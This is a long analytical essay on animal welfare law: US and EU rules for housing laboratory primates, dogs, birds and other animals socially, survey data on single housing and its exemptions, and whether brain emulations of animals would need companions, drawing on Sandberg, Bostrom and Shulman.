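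In 2001 the Department of Agriculture required that social marine mammals be housed with compatible companions, except when company would be bad for the animal. Marine mammals' social lives vary widely, as primates' do, so this rule weakens the department's case for refusing a similar one for primates. One explanation for the contrast is that marine mammals live mostly in aquariums and marine parks, where animals are rarely kept alone for experiments. The marine mammal rule contains no exception for research.

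Among birds, the Animal Welfare Act excludes only those bred for research, but the department had no specific standards for other birds until APHIS's *Standards for Birds Not Bred for Use in Research* (2023). The Act covers a parrot in a zoo but still excludes a zebra finch that a laboratory bred for an experiment.

Most of the social provision for birds repeats the primate rule, including the test of what people know about the species in nature. But a separate section requires that "socially dependent birds, such as clutch-mates" (birds hatched from the same set of eggs), live in social groups. American law imposes no such duty for primates. The veterinarian can exempt an individual bird for its health or well-being or for "specific management needs", and an animal care committee can approve an experiment that rules out grouping. APHIS does not define social dependence in that section, but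 the example suggests that it comes from being raised together. Two hand-raised parrots from one clutch might count as dependent on each other, while two adults of the same species who have never met might not.

US federal regulations in the eCFR do not require dogs to be housed with other dogs. They require dogs who share an enclosure to be compatible and prohibit certain combinations, such as a female in heat with an adult male. A dog kept without "sensory contact" with another dog must get positive physical contact with people at least once a day, but the regulations set no minimum length for it. Hearing or smelling another dog may count as sensory contact, so a dog who can hear barking through a wall may not qualify for the daily human contact.

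The requirement for daily human contact is in a section about exercise. A research facility may be exempt from "the requirements of this section" if exercise would be wrong for certain dogs for scientific reasons. Read literally, this exemption would also cancel the daily human contact, although an experiment that rules out exercise does not usually rule out human contact. The section also gives laboratories a small incentive to group dogs, because dogs in groups with the full space allowance for each animal need no extra exercise, while a dog alone in a standard-sized enclosure does.

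Unlike most of the others, the rule for dogs recognises that a companion may belong to another species. Dogs have lived with people for thousands of years, and many seek out human company even when other dogs are available. But a few minutes a day with a technician cannot replace a companion who is there all night. The gap between this minimum and Europe's four-hour limit on housing a dog alone does not reflect any disagreement about whether dogs are social.

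### Flies and zebrafish

Neither law covers fruit flies, but flies and larval zebrafish are likely to be among the first emulated animals. Experiments have found that isolation changes both.

Ganguly-Fitzgerald, Donlea and Shaw (2006), in *Waking Experience Affects Sleep Need in Drosophila*, kept some flies alone for several days and others in a crowd, then recorded each fly's sleep while it was alone. Flies from the crowd slept more during the day. The difference depended on sight and smell, so physical contact alone did not explain it.

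Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Chronic social isolation signals starvation and reduces sleep in Drosophila* that flies who had lived alone for about a week slept less and ate more than flies from groups, but a single day alone had no such effect. The long-isolated flies had food throughout, yet gene activity in their brains resembled that of starving flies. The researchers traced the changes in sleep and eating to a small set of neurons. When they activated these neurons in flies who had been alone only briefly, the flies slept less and ate more, as the long-isolated flies had.

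These results show that a fly's brain detects the absence of other flies and responds to it over days, but not that the fly minds being alone. The 2006 experiment supports another reading, in which flies in a crowd have more to process and need more sleep, and isolated flies sleep less only because they need less. The lost sleep and overeating in the 2021 experiment fit that reading less well, but a brain state that resembles hunger need not be unpleasant in an insect. It is also hard to choose a baseline for comparison. Wild flies are neither solitary nor members of stable groups. They gather on rotting fruit to feed and mate, then leave, so a vial packed with flies for a week is no more natural than a vial with one.

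Zebrafish are much more clearly social. Adults swim in shoals, and SCHEER (2023) advised against keeping fewer than five in a tank for long periods, so a pair would be too few, though it is enough for macaques. Young larvae do not shoal. They usually become attracted to other fish in the third week of life, well after they start to feed themselves and come under the Directive.

Growing up alone can still affect larvae. *Early-life social experience shapes social avoidance reactions in larval zebrafish* (Groneberg et al., 2020) describes tests on week-old larvae that had been raised in isolation. Larvae mostly avoid each other at that age, but the isolated ones reacted to others from further away and swam off more forcefully, often with the kind of burst that fish use to escape predators. So an animal too young to seek company may still need it to develop normally.

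*Whole-brain mapping of socially isolated zebrafish reveals that lonely fish are not loners* (Tunbak et al., 2020) reports the effects of isolation at the age when zebrafish start to shoal. The researchers raised some fish alone from fertilisation to three weeks and isolated others only for the last two days. They then let each fish choose between a place where it could see other fish and one where it could not. Isolation weakened the usual preference for company. Some fish raised normally also avoided others, but their brain activity differed from that of the isolated fish. Isolation had changed activity in regions linked to stress and to processing social signals. A drug that lowers serotonin activity restored the isolated fish's interest in others.

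This is the best evidence in either species that avoiding company and being deprived of it are different conditions, even if they look the same. A laboratory that tested only whether an animal approaches others could mistake the effects of isolation for a solitary temperament. As with the flies, the experiments measured brain activity and behaviour, not suffering, and the fish were laboratory strains in small chambers.

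### How much a species label can settle

Classifying a species as social or solitary can settle whether a laboratory must justify housing an animal alone. The laboratory should need a reason if the species is social, but not if good field evidence shows that adults live and sleep alone, as with Syrian hamsters. The classification can also prevent obvious mistakes, such as housing dolphins alone or adult female hamsters together.

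Whether a species counts as social is only a limited guide to how a particular animal should be housed, and some European rules already reflect this. A cat may live alone if she is due to give birth within two weeks or has kittens under four weeks old, while the limit for other cats is 24 hours. For great and blue tits, the European Commission set 3 square metres for a bird alone, 1 square metre for each bird in a single-sex group and 2 for each bird in a mixed pair. Surprisingly, these allowances don't vary by season, even though tits defend territories in spring and join flocks in winter. Tits kept under winter lighting might do better in a group than SCHEER's general preference for single housing suggests.

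Whether two animals can live together may depend on the lighting schedule, which a list of species could not include. Male Siberian hamsters kept on short, winter-like days attack intruders more than males on long days. In mouse lemurs, conflict between males occurs instead during the longer days of the breeding season.

Rearing is the most awkward factor because it can make an animal of a social species look solitary. The isolated zebrafish avoided company, and some nursery-reared macaques gained little from a partner. An animal that a laboratory raised alone may not get on with others, but that is a result of how it was raised. This can justify keeping it apart from a companion that would hurt it, but not raising the next animal alone.

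## How animals come to be housed alone: exemptions and their use

Rhesus macaques are social animals, yet thousands of them live alone in laboratories. American and European rules both let laboratories exempt an animal from social housing for certain reasons, such as illness or the needs of an experiment. But the reason laboratories give most often is that they have no partner for the monkey, which neither set of rules lists as a ground for an exemption.

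### The exemption clauses

In the United States, section 3.81 of the Code of Federal Regulations gives a laboratory two ways to keep a primate alone. First, the laboratory's own plan may provide for separate housing for a monkey that "exhibits vicious or overly aggressive behavior" or is debilitated, for instance by arthritis, and for keeping infectious monkeys apart from healthy ones. Second, the attending veterinarian can exempt an individual animal from the plan for its health or well-being, and the animal care committee can exempt one for scientific reasons.

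In Europe, Article 33 of the Directive, *Care and accommodation*, lets member states allow exemptions "for scientific, animal-welfare or animal-health reasons".

| Ground for living alone | Who decides | Record | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: aggression or debility | the laboratory, under its plan and the veterinarian's direction | the plan | none specified |
| US: contagious disease | the veterinarian | the plan | none specified |
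| US: the animal's health, condition or well-being | the veterinarian | a reason for each animal | every 30 days, unless the condition is permanent |
| US: scientific need | the animal care committee | the approved research proposal | at least once a year |
| EU: science, animal welfare or animal health | the member state | none specified in Article 33 | none specified, but single housing must last no longer than necessary |

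The first and third rows overlap but involve very different amounts of paperwork. Suppose a veterinarian thinks a male macaque is too aggressive to live with others. If she exempts him from the plan for his own well-being, she must record why and review the case every 30 days. If the plan already provides that aggressive monkeys live alone, the rule requires neither. A laboratory with many monkeys that it considers aggressive has an obvious reason to write that provision into its plan.

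The exception for contagious disease does not justify housing every infected monkey alone. Laboratories must keep infectious monkeys away from healthy ones, but two monkeys with the same infection can share a cage. If a whole group may be infected, it can stay together during diagnosis and treatment.

In the United States, an exemption allows a laboratory to depart from its own plan for a particular monkey. If the plan does not provide for that monkey to have a companion, the laboratory needs no exemption to house the monkey alone, so exemption records leave out some monkeys who live alone. Laboratories must show these records on request to the department and to any federal agency that funds the work, but the rule has no provision for public access.

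Scientific exemptions are probably the hardest for an outsider to question. An inspector can check that the approved proposal contains a reason and that the committee has reviewed it within the past year. But Congress barred the department from interfering with the design of research, so the inspector is in a weak position to argue that the reason is bad.

Under the European rules, the state formally decides whether an animal may be housed alone, so the decision is at least made outside the laboratory. How closely anyone examines each case varies by country. The British code of practice, which *Evaluating Behavioral Management Practices for Laboratory Nonhuman Primates* quotes beside the American and European texts, also says that researchers who want to house an animal alone for an experiment should decide this together with the animal technician and the person who advises on the animals'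 well-being.

Some American institutions follow a stricter standard than section 3.81. Under NIH's *Behavioral Management of Nonhuman Primates* (2024), the policy for the agency's own laboratories, primates should live in stable pairs or groups "whenever possible" unless the committee approves an exemption or there is a veterinary reason for one. The department included "whenever possible" in its 1989 draft but then dropped it.

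### Contact owed to a monkey alone

Even with an exemption, a laboratory still has some duties to provide social contact. In the United States, the ban on isolation described above still protects a monkey who lives alone, unless the veterinarian has waived it for her safety. If she can't see and hear others, the laboratory must give her "special attention" in its plan for improving her surroundings. It must do the same for a monkey who shows signs of psychological distress, which would include biting herself.

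It is less clear whether these duties still apply under a scientific exemption. The better reading is that a committee can't approve complete isolation alone, because the rule gives the decision about sight and hearing to the veterinarian. Read literally, though, the rule would allow it, because the committee may exempt a monkey from "some or all" of the plan, and the requirement about seeing and hearing others is in the part of the rule that governs plans.

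The European wording covers more senses, but it is ambiguous. The laboratory must maintain "visual, auditory, olfactory and/or tactile contact". The more natural reading is that it must maintain whatever contact the reason for the exemption allows. For example, a monkey who has to eat alone so that researchers can measure her food does not need a solid wall between her and her neighbour. But a laboratory could claim that "or" makes smell alone enough. The British code has "and" instead of "and/or", but adds "where possible".

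Neither law requires the neighbours to be monkeys she knows, which may be a real omission. Kate Baker, the Tulane primate researcher who co-wrote the 2019–20 survey, told NPR that monkeys show less stress with a familiar partner in the cage or even within sight (*Scientists Push To House More Lab Monkeys In Pairs*, 2017). A laboratory that has to separate two partners could help them at almost no cost by putting their cages opposite each other.

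The larger difference is how long single housing may last. European rules limit it to "the minimum period necessary". The American rule has no such limit, so a committee can approve single housing for a whole study and renew the approval every year. In an infection study, for example, monkeys can't pass on the infection before the researchers have infected any of them. They could live in pairs until then, and again afterwards if tests show that they have the same infection status. If the laboratory saves up samples to test in batches, the monkeys spend longer alone waiting for results.

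The American Society of Primatologists' *Social Housing for Nonhuman Primates Housed in Captive Settings* (2014, revised September 2026) recommends limiting each scientific exemption to the phases of a study that need it. The recommendation covers part-time pairing and contact through a barrier as well as single housing. In Europe, the phrase about the minimum period arguably makes this compulsory already.

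### Three surveys

Baker has worked on three surveys of how American laboratories house their primates. *Survey of environmental enhancement programs for laboratory primates* (Baker, Weed and Crockett, 2007) reported the first, from 2003. *Survey of 2014 behavioral management programs for laboratory primates* (Baker, 2016) reported the second. The third, from 2019–20, also covered Europe.

| US facilities | 2003 | 2014 | 2019–20 |
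|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities that took part | 22 | 27 or 41 | 29 |
| All primates living socially | 73% | 83% | 80% |
| Indoor primates living socially | 46% | 64% | 65% |

The last row better reflects how monkeys in experiments are housed, because the outdoor animals are mostly in breeding colonies. The figure in that row rose by 18 percentage points in 11 years and by one point in the next six. The 2003 survey cites one from 1994, in which 38% of indoor macaques lived socially. By 2003, 44% of caged macaques did, so most of the improvement seems to have come in the following decade.

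Published accounts disagree about how many facilities took part in 2014. Baker's abstract gives 27, but that can't be the total, because the 2026 article reports that 41 returned questionnaires, with 33 answers to a question about monkeys who wear collars. The most likely explanation is that 41 facilities replied and only 27 gave usable animal counts, but neither text confirms this.

The figures for 2003 also differ. Baker says 59% of indoor primates were housed alone, while the original report implies 54%. One figure may cover only cages and the other all indoor housing. Depending on the figures used, single housing fell by between 18 and 24 percentage points by 2014, which is a substantial drop. However, facilities volunteered for each survey and the latest one was anonymous, so some of the drop could come from different facilities responding.

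The overall figure stopped rising after 2014 even though some species did much better.

| Indoor primates in the US living socially | 2003 | 2014 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baboons | 7% | 21% | 61% |
| Pig-tailed macaque | 15% | 42% | 69% |
| Long-tailed macaque | 38% | 77% | 77% |
| Rhesus macaque | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Common marmoset | 78% | 87% | 78% |

The article labels these figures as percentages of facilities but discusses them as levels of social housing, so they appear to be shares of animals. Rhesus and long-tailed macaques made up more than four fifths of the indoor primates, and the level of social housing did not change for either species after 2014. For rhesus macaques, it has hardly risen since 2003.

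The comparison with Europe needs care because the 2019–20 survey covered 47,367 primates in the United States but only 2,799 in the EU (with one Swiss facility) and 676 in Britain. Indoor primates were much more likely to live socially in Britain than in the United States, yet the share of caged rhesus macaques living socially was 47–49% in all three regions. If 96% of the 676 British animals lived socially, only about 27 lived alone, so the British figure for caged rhesus macaques covers roughly 50 animals at most. That is too few to show that a stricter law makes no difference to this species.

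*Opportunities for Refinement of Non-Human Primate Vaccine Studies*, by Prescott, Clark and colleagues (2021), uses the same survey to count the facilities that housed all their primates socially. Five of the six British facilities did, as did 46% of those in the EU and 32% in the United States. So more than half of the EU facilities kept at least one primate alone, even though EU law makes social housing the default.

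### Where the 84% comes from

The campaigners' petition of May 2014 alleged that single housing had not become rarer since the 1991 rule. The Association of Primate Veterinarians, whose members look after laboratory primates, responded with its own survey. In *Association of Primate Veterinarians 2014 Nonhuman Primate Housing Survey*, Bennett (2016) reported that 84% of primates lived in pairs or groups, 20 percentage points more than in a survey the department ran in 2000 and 2001.

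The association's board supported the survey, and Bennett says the data were meant to refute the petition. PRIM&R, an American organisation for people who oversee research ethics, published the plan before the questionnaires went out. The plan describes the aim as addressing "some of the misinformation in the petition". Because the conclusion was announced before the data were collected, readers have reason to check what the survey counted.

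In this case the figure itself seems to be right. The survey covered about 90% of the primates in American research facilities, which must include the breeding colonies that those facilities keep. Baker's survey for the same year found that 83% of all the primates it counted were housed socially. Of its 59,636 primates, 31,720 lived in group enclosures and 27,916 in indoor cages. About 65% of the caged animals lived socially, and adding the group enclosures brings the total to just under 84%. The rate is therefore about 65% or 84%, depending on whether the breeding colonies are counted.

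The lower figure is more useful for the petition's question, which was about primates used in research, because a facility could raise the higher one by breeding more monkeys outdoors, without finding a partner for any caged monkey. The petition's allegation was still wrong about indoor primates as a whole, since far more of them lived socially in 2014 than in 2003, but it was close to the truth for rhesus macaques.

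Campaigners have published contested numbers too. In *Single Housing of Primates in US Laboratories*, Chandna, Niebo and colleagues (2015) examined what laboratories had reported to the department about primates housed alone for experiments. Three of the four authors worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals. The number of facilities reporting such housing rose from 30 in 2010 to 53 in 2013, and they judged that 47% of the 2013 facilities gave inadequate information or justification. The rise does not show that more monkeys lived alone, especially as Baker's surveys found the opposite. Laboratories may have become more careful about reporting. The poor justifications are more worrying, because outsiders have little besides the written reason to judge an exemption by.

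### The missing partner

In the 2019–20 survey, 44 facilities reported why some of their primates lived alone. The table shows the percentage of facilities that gave each reason, with the 2014 American figures for comparison.

| Reason | EU | UK | US | US in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No partner available | 91% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Scientific exemption | 60% | 33% | 83% | 72% |
| Behavioural or welfare exemption | 36% | 100% | 73% | 49% |
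| Clinical exemption | 14% | 33% | 37% | 51% |
| Single housing needed at short notice | 11% | 33% | 45% | 15% |
| Lack of space or caging | 11% | 0% | 41% | 28% |
| Lack of time or staff | 11% | 0% | 33% | 36% |
| Cost | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

No facility in any region gave as a reason the belief that company does monkeys no good. The other figures are easy to over-read because they count facilities, not monkeys, so a laboratory with one macaque without a partner counts the same as one with 500. The typical American facility in the survey held 1,377 primates and the typical British one 28, and a very large colony will nearly always contain at least one monkey without a partner. The percentages also seem to be based on different numbers of answers. Across all regions, 98% of facilities reported a lack of partners but only 91% reported any practical constraint, which is impossible if both percentages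 describe the same facilities.

Even so, lack of partners is the leading reason for single housing in every region. The 1989 American draft would have made it an explicit exception. Under the rule that replaced the draft, a laboratory doesn't need an exception, because its plan can limit social housing to cases where a partner is available. The *Guide*, in a passage quoted by the American Society of Primatologists, accepts experimental reasons and social incompatibility as grounds for single housing, but a monkey who has never met another monkey has not been shown to be incompatible.

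The European Directive is stricter still on paper. It allows exemptions only for scientific, welfare or health reasons, and a shortage of monkeys is none of these. A laboratory could argue on welfare grounds that the only available companion would hurt the monkey. If there is no other monkey in the building, the laboratory seems to be in breach unless it gets one.

The laboratory may also have created the situation it describes as "no partner available". A facility may hold several monkeys who live alone and are not paired because one is male, one is infected, one is due to start a different study and one has failed an introduction. Each of these obstacles has a possible remedy. A vasectomy or contraceptive implant makes a male a possible companion for a female. Infecting a study's animals at the same time leaves more monkeys with matching infection status. British facilities typically receive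 monkeys in established pairs or groups, so fewer arrive as strangers.

Failed introductions may be the most avoidable cause of single housing. Many facilities, including more than nine in ten in the EU, accept that an introduction has worked only after they see friendly behaviour. But one such behaviour, grooming, is a weak sign of a good match and is rare in the first hours. Tolerating each other's presence and threatening other monkeys together are more common and more accurate signs. Staff who separate two macaques because they have not groomed may be ending a pairing that would have lasted, and if no other partner is available, both go back to living alone.

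The American rule on cage size probably leads laboratories to house more primates alone. *Inspection Report* (Frank 2026), a government veterinarian's record of a March visit to the University of California, Davis, lists three enclosures where primates living together had less space than the rule requires. One held a male and a female macaque, both about five years old. A laboratory could correct such a violation by giving the pair a bigger cage, but separating them is cheaper. Requiring enough space for two monkeys is reasonable, but inspectors have no similar measurement for citing a laboratory that keeps both monkeys alone.

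### Experiments that seemed to need single housing

Scientific exemptions are the second most common reason American facilities report for single housing, after lack of partners, and the specific grounds for them have changed a lot. For each device, the table shows the percentage of American facilities using it that reported it as a reason for single housing.

| Device | 2014 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
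| Tether connecting the monkey to equipment | 85% | 62% |
| Jacket | 57% | 0% |
| Eye coil, which tracks eye movements | 45% | 0% |
| Implant on the skull | 31% | 8% |
| Collar | 24% | 0% |

The number of facilities is small in each case, between ten and 33, but the drop is large and appears for every device. Mollie Bloomsmith, who ran behavioural management at the Yerkes primate centre in Atlanta, told NPR that researchers used to assume a cage mate would pull out any implant or hardware. When laboratories tried pairing monkeys that had them, it usually went well. For jackets and collars at least, much of the earlier single housing was probably unnecessary.

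Three quarters of the American facilities for which it was relevant gave the risk of cross-infection as a reason for housing animals alone, as did half of those in the EU. At Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, researchers kept pig-tailed macaques in separate cages for two decades after infecting them with a monkey form of HIV, in case partners exchanged viruses. Then a veterinarian, Bob Adams, persuaded them to try housing the monkeys in pairs. Kelly Metcalf Pate, who studied the virus in these monkeys, said that pairing improved the science, because loneliness can suppress the immune system and most people with HIV do not live in isolation.

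The Johns Hopkins team had reason to worry, since a partner who passes on a different strain could ruin a result. But *Evaluating Behavioral Management Practices for Laboratory Nonhuman Primates* reports that several facilities house monkeys in groups during work on the same virus, tuberculosis and other infections without detecting transmission between them. This may not hold for every disease, because how easily an infection spreads depends on the germ, the strain and the amount of it. Still, the word "infection" in a proposal should not be enough to justify housing an animal alone. According to Prescott and colleagues, oversight bodies vary in what they accept as reasonable grounds in such studies, which can last for months.

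Urine collection was the only scientific reason that British facilities gave for housing animals alone. It usually means putting the animal alone in a metabolic cage. Some drug studies could use a cage built for a group, because pooled urine has given the same average and variation as samples from monkeys housed alone. If the researcher needs to know what each monkey excreted, staff can instead separate the monkeys briefly behind bars or train them to give samples. Laboratories that measure each monkey's food intake can separate partners during the day and reunite them at night, when paired monkeys huddle most. They can also use feeders that open only for the monkey with the right microchip, though these are expensive.

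Tethers remain an obstacle to social housing in some laboratories because a partner can get tangled in the line. Some cages let tethered monkeys touch through a barrier, and some facilities have housed a tethered monkey with an untethered one who was already her companion. The survey did not establish how widely or how successfully laboratories use such cages.

### Monkeys judged too aggressive

In the United States, the share of facilities reporting behavioural or welfare exemptions rose from 49% to 73% between 2014 and 2019–20, while the share reporting clinical ones fell. The survey did not collect the reasons for the behavioural exemptions, so the rise is hard to interpret. Laboratories may be attempting more introductions and therefore recording more failures, or staff may be applying the label too freely.

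A case in Georgia suggests how easily that can happen. When federal inspectors visited Augusta University in about 2015, they found roughly 50 monkeys, nearly all living alone. An official told a local newspaper that the monkeys had lived that way for most of their lives and were too aggressive to pair. The university then hired someone with long experience of primates, who introduced the monkeys to one another gradually and watched them closely. The university's director of veterinary services told NPR that 60% of the animals lived socially by 2017.

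The university's original judgement was therefore wrong for more than half of its monkeys, assuming the colony had not changed much in the meantime. Some of the remaining 40% may really have been dangerous to others, but nobody could have identified them without trying to house the monkeys together.

The American Society of Primatologists similarly concludes that laboratories should set objective criteria for the aggression exception, review its use routinely, and not apply it to whole classes of animals without published evidence. The society does not accept fear of wounds or of a citation, or a lack of money or cages, as enough reason to make single housing the default. It argues that single housing tends to cost more in the long run, because monkeys who develop abnormal behaviour need more care and produce more variable data, so researchers need more animals. The argument is plausible,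 but the policy gives no figures. The Association of Primate Veterinarians (2019) likewise treats shortages of equipment and staff as organisational problems.

### The complaint at Arizona State University

According to Rise for Animals' *The Loneliest Monkeys in America* (2026), 16 long-tailed macaques arrived at Arizona State University in March 2025. An anonymous complainant then told federal regulators that the laboratory refused to house any of them together. Management had reportedly said the males might fight, which would threaten the study. The complainant objected that eight of the 16 were female and that managers had rejected staff feedback without trying even limited contact. Several monkeys were "supposed to exhibit" self-biting, which the complainant thought a companion might reduce.

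An inspector visited in May, reviewed the records and looked at the monkeys, but issued no citation. Rise for Animals takes this as proof that the system allows a laboratory to keep a monkey housed alone while she bites herself.

The account is one-sided. It quotes neither the inspector's report nor a reply from the university, and the complaint is unverified. The complainant had apparently only heard that some monkeys bit themselves, but the article later describes them all as "left to mutilate themselves". It also describes them as cut off from their own kind, but if they lived in one room they could probably see and hear each other. The rule would have required that unless the veterinarian had found it dangerous.

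If the complaint is accurate, the reason given was fair for the males but poor for the females. In the study of long-tailed macaques described above, fighting broke up many of the male pairs, under harsh conditions, but none of the female pairs. The eight females could have lived in four pairs. The researchers might have wanted to house both sexes alike so that effects of housing would not be mistaken for sex differences. That would be a scientific reason, but it would not rule out letting all 16 touch a neighbour through bars, which seems to serve female long-tailed macaques fairly well.

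The lack of a citation is weak evidence that the decision was good. The exception for aggression covers a monkey who "exhibits" it, so fear that males might fight does not qualify. But if the animal care committee had approved single housing in the research proposal, the monkeys had a valid exemption. The inspector would then have had little to check beyond the paperwork and whether any distressed monkeys were getting special attention.

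### Are the exemptions loopholes?

Rise for Animals calls it a loophole that a laboratory's own veterinarian and committee decide whether to exempt animals from social housing. Kathleen Conlee, an advocate at the Humane Society of the United States who once worked at a primate facility, told NPR that much of the American standard is about how laboratories can exempt themselves. Eric Hutchinson, a laboratory veterinarian at Johns Hopkins, also criticized how exemptions are justified. He said "It's not that hard to come up with a reasonable-sounding justification" until you hear of someone doing the same work with monkeys housed together.

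The defence of exemptions is that some monkeys and some studies need them, which is clearly true. Two macaques who fight in a small cage cannot get away from each other, and the injuries can kill. A law without exemptions would force staff to put a monkey back with a partner who had wounded her. In the Glickman case, the judges expected any requirement for social housing to need broad exceptions, and Europe's stricter rule has them too. The people who know a monkey are also well placed to judge whether she can live with another.

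Committee members are in a worse position to judge whether an experiment needs single housing, because the scientists asking for the exemption are their colleagues. American law requires the committee to have a member from outside the institution, but that member doesn't have to know anything about monkeys. The American Society of Primatologists wants committees to consider including someone with doctoral-level training in primate behaviour, and to check each request against the literature or the practice of other facilities.

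Checking whether other laboratories collect the same data from paired monkeys seems the right way to separate necessary exemptions from unnecessary ones. If they do, the committee should refuse the exemption or ask what is different about this study. This check would have ended the single housing of monkeys with jackets and collars sooner, and it would still have let a veterinarian separate two monkeys who fight.

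It would not help a monkey who lives alone because her laboratory has no partner for her, since no committee has to approve that. USDA's *Options for Meeting Social Needs of Primates* does advise laboratories that stable housing with a partner of the same species is usually the simplest way to meet a primate's needs. American rules could treat lack of a partner as a temporary exemption, with a recorded reason and the 30-day review that already applies when a veterinarian exempts a sick animal. The laboratory would have to explain every month what it had done to find her a partner.

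## Whether an emulated animal needs company

A laboratory that ran an emulated macaque by itself would not need an exemption, because no housing rule covers emulated animals. Whether a rule should cover them depends largely on whether they would need company. The main argument that they would has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A social animal needs company, and going without it harms her.
2. A faithful emulation of her brain reproduces the organisation that gives rise to this need.
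3. People should treat anything that reproduces this organisation as having the need, unless there is evidence that it does not.
4. Therefore, people owe the emulated animal the same minimum of company as the living one.

The third premise adapts a principle from *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) by Anders Sandberg, a former computational neuroscientist then at Oxford University. He proposed it for emulated animals in general, and most of his examples concern pain. In a 2013 talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he also suggested that virtual environments might be too boring for the minds in them, which is closer to the question of company. Applying his principle to social housing is still an inference.

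### The living animal's need

An animal may need company because it fails to develop or function properly without others, or because it feels bad without them. There is good evidence that macaques need company for the first reason, and some evidence that even flies do, since they sleep less and eat more after a week alone. We can only infer from behaviour and physiology whether being alone feels bad to an animal. The inference is fairly strong for macaques, whose brains are much like ours, and weak for flies.

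The argument for giving an emulated animal company depends on company mattering to the living animal, or something close to that. It isn't enough that the animal functions badly without company. An engine fails without oil, but letting it run dry doesn't wrong the engine. The claim that company matters to the animal is well supported for macaques but doubtful for fruit flies, which may be among the first animals emulated. Sloat's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* reports that Sandberg expected the earliest attempts to use animals with well-defined nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, and later ones to use mice.

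The size of the harm would also depend on the age of the animal whose brain the researchers scanned. For an emulation of an adult macaque, the best evidence comes from adults that lose their companions, and they suffer much milder harm than Harlow's infants did. An emulation of an infant that grew up alone in a simulated room would be closer to Harlow's monkeys.

### What an emulation would have to copy

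*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes Sandberg's definition of emulation, which requires the software's internal causal structure to be essentially the same as the brain's. Software that reproduces the brain's lower-level functions in this way also reproduces its higher-level ones. If a macaque's need for company is one of those higher-level functions, any program that met the definition would reproduce it. The second premise, that a faithful emulation would reproduce this need, is therefore nearly true by definition, and the question is whether a particular program is a faithful emulation.

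A partial emulation might not need company at all. "Neurons are so much more than just nodes," the neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine (2025), pointing out that they are living cells with DNA and specialised structures. This matters because the effects of isolation build up slowly. Flies show them after a week but not after a day. A model that computes only electrical signals passing through fixed wiring has few ways to accumulate such effects, so a week alone might affect it no more than a day.

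An emulation's need for company could also be distorted. Suppose researchers reproduced the brain circuits that make a macaque seek grooming, but gave the simulated body no skin sensitive enough to feel it. The emulated macaque would want to be groomed, but no companion could satisfy that want. Or an error might leave the circuits that register the absence of others permanently active, even when companions were present.

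Sandberg raised a similar worry about human emulations in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, saying that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to care for. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom both Gizmodo and Sloat quote, compared the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. So imperfection makes an emulation less likely to need company, but it also makes any need it does have more likely to go unmet.

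### Distress or a modelling error?

Behaviour is a poor guide to whether an emulated animal needs company. If a living macaque circled its cage for hours, this would be a stereotypy and a possible sign of poor welfare, but in an emulated macaque the same behaviour might come from one group of connections being slightly too strong. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly turned the wrong way when its legs received stronger signals on one side. An error like that could make an emulated animal walk in circles even if nothing was wrong from its point of view.

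An emulated animal may look calm only because its body cannot show distress. The brain of Eon Systems' virtual fly, for example, steers its body through only a handful of neurons. A state like loneliness, if the brain entered one, would have very few ways to affect how the fly moves.

Even a simple program can show convincing pain behaviour. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe a program that learns from rewards and penalties and controls a virtual animal whose damage sensors trigger penalties. It would learn to protect an injured limb and look for virtual painkillers, which are among the signs scientists use to identify pain in animals. Bostrom and Shulman consider this some reason to take the program's welfare seriously, but they accept that it might lack important internal features.

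However, signs of distress could reflect real suffering even if a bug caused them. Chomanski describes the concern that engineering errors could cause real suffering in artificial minds, and that researchers might neither recognise it nor know to stop it. Finding the error would explain the distress but wouldn't show that it was fake, just as a person whose depression comes from a faulty thyroid is still depressed.

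### Sandberg's principle

BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's recommendation to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. He does not claim that an emulated mouse would be conscious. He told Live Science that people are unlikely to agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it, so his approach is "better safe than sorry".

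One of his reasons is that someone who pinches the simulated tail of an emulated mouse acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real one. This would be a reason not to do it even if the emulated mouse felt nothing. But it is a weak reason to provide company, because someone can leave an emulated macaque alone without any cruel impulse, just by running a single copy of the program.

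Sandberg's argument from ignorance is more relevant. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he points out that we have no experience of being anything other than flesh and blood. That we have never encountered suffering software is therefore weak evidence about whether it could exist.

Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, makes a similar point with a story about two pest exterminators. They have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one hears what might be knocking. The other asks whether it was just the wind, and because the first isn't certain, they start fumigating. Bostrom calls this reckless and argues that uncertainty about digital minds is likewise a reason for precautions, especially easy and inexpensive ones.

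That last condition matters for company, because a second emulated animal needs about as much computing as the first. Sandberg's own examples of precautions, such as giving an emulation virtual painkillers or leaving out the signals that correspond to pain, need fairly few resources. Researchers should certainly check whether an emulated animal can suffer, but it is less obvious that the possibility alone justifies running a second one as a companion.

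For this reason, a graded version of the principle seems better than Sandberg's, which gives an emulation the same treatment as the corresponding animal whenever its status is uncertain. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that an emulated macaque can suffer has a good reason not to leave it running alone for months without purpose. She has a weaker reason to abandon a valuable experiment if she can't afford a second emulation to keep the macaque company. But she can often reduce the risk at no extra expense by running the emulation for less time.

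Sandberg told Ars Technica that he was not worried about any simulation that existed at the time, though he expected that to change within a few years. He once wondered whether he had killed something when turning off his office computer deleted a neural network, but he decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he squashed as he walked across the floor.

A draft of his paper also admitted that we do not yet understand suffering well. In *Ethics of brain emulation*, an online discussion of the draft, one reader found it hard to take seriously a paper on suffering software when the paper never defined suffering, and another replied by quoting that admission. The complaint is a fair criticism of a theory, but it matters less for a practical rule. Congress never defined psychological well-being either, and a veterinarian can still tell that a macaque who bites her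 own arm lacks it.

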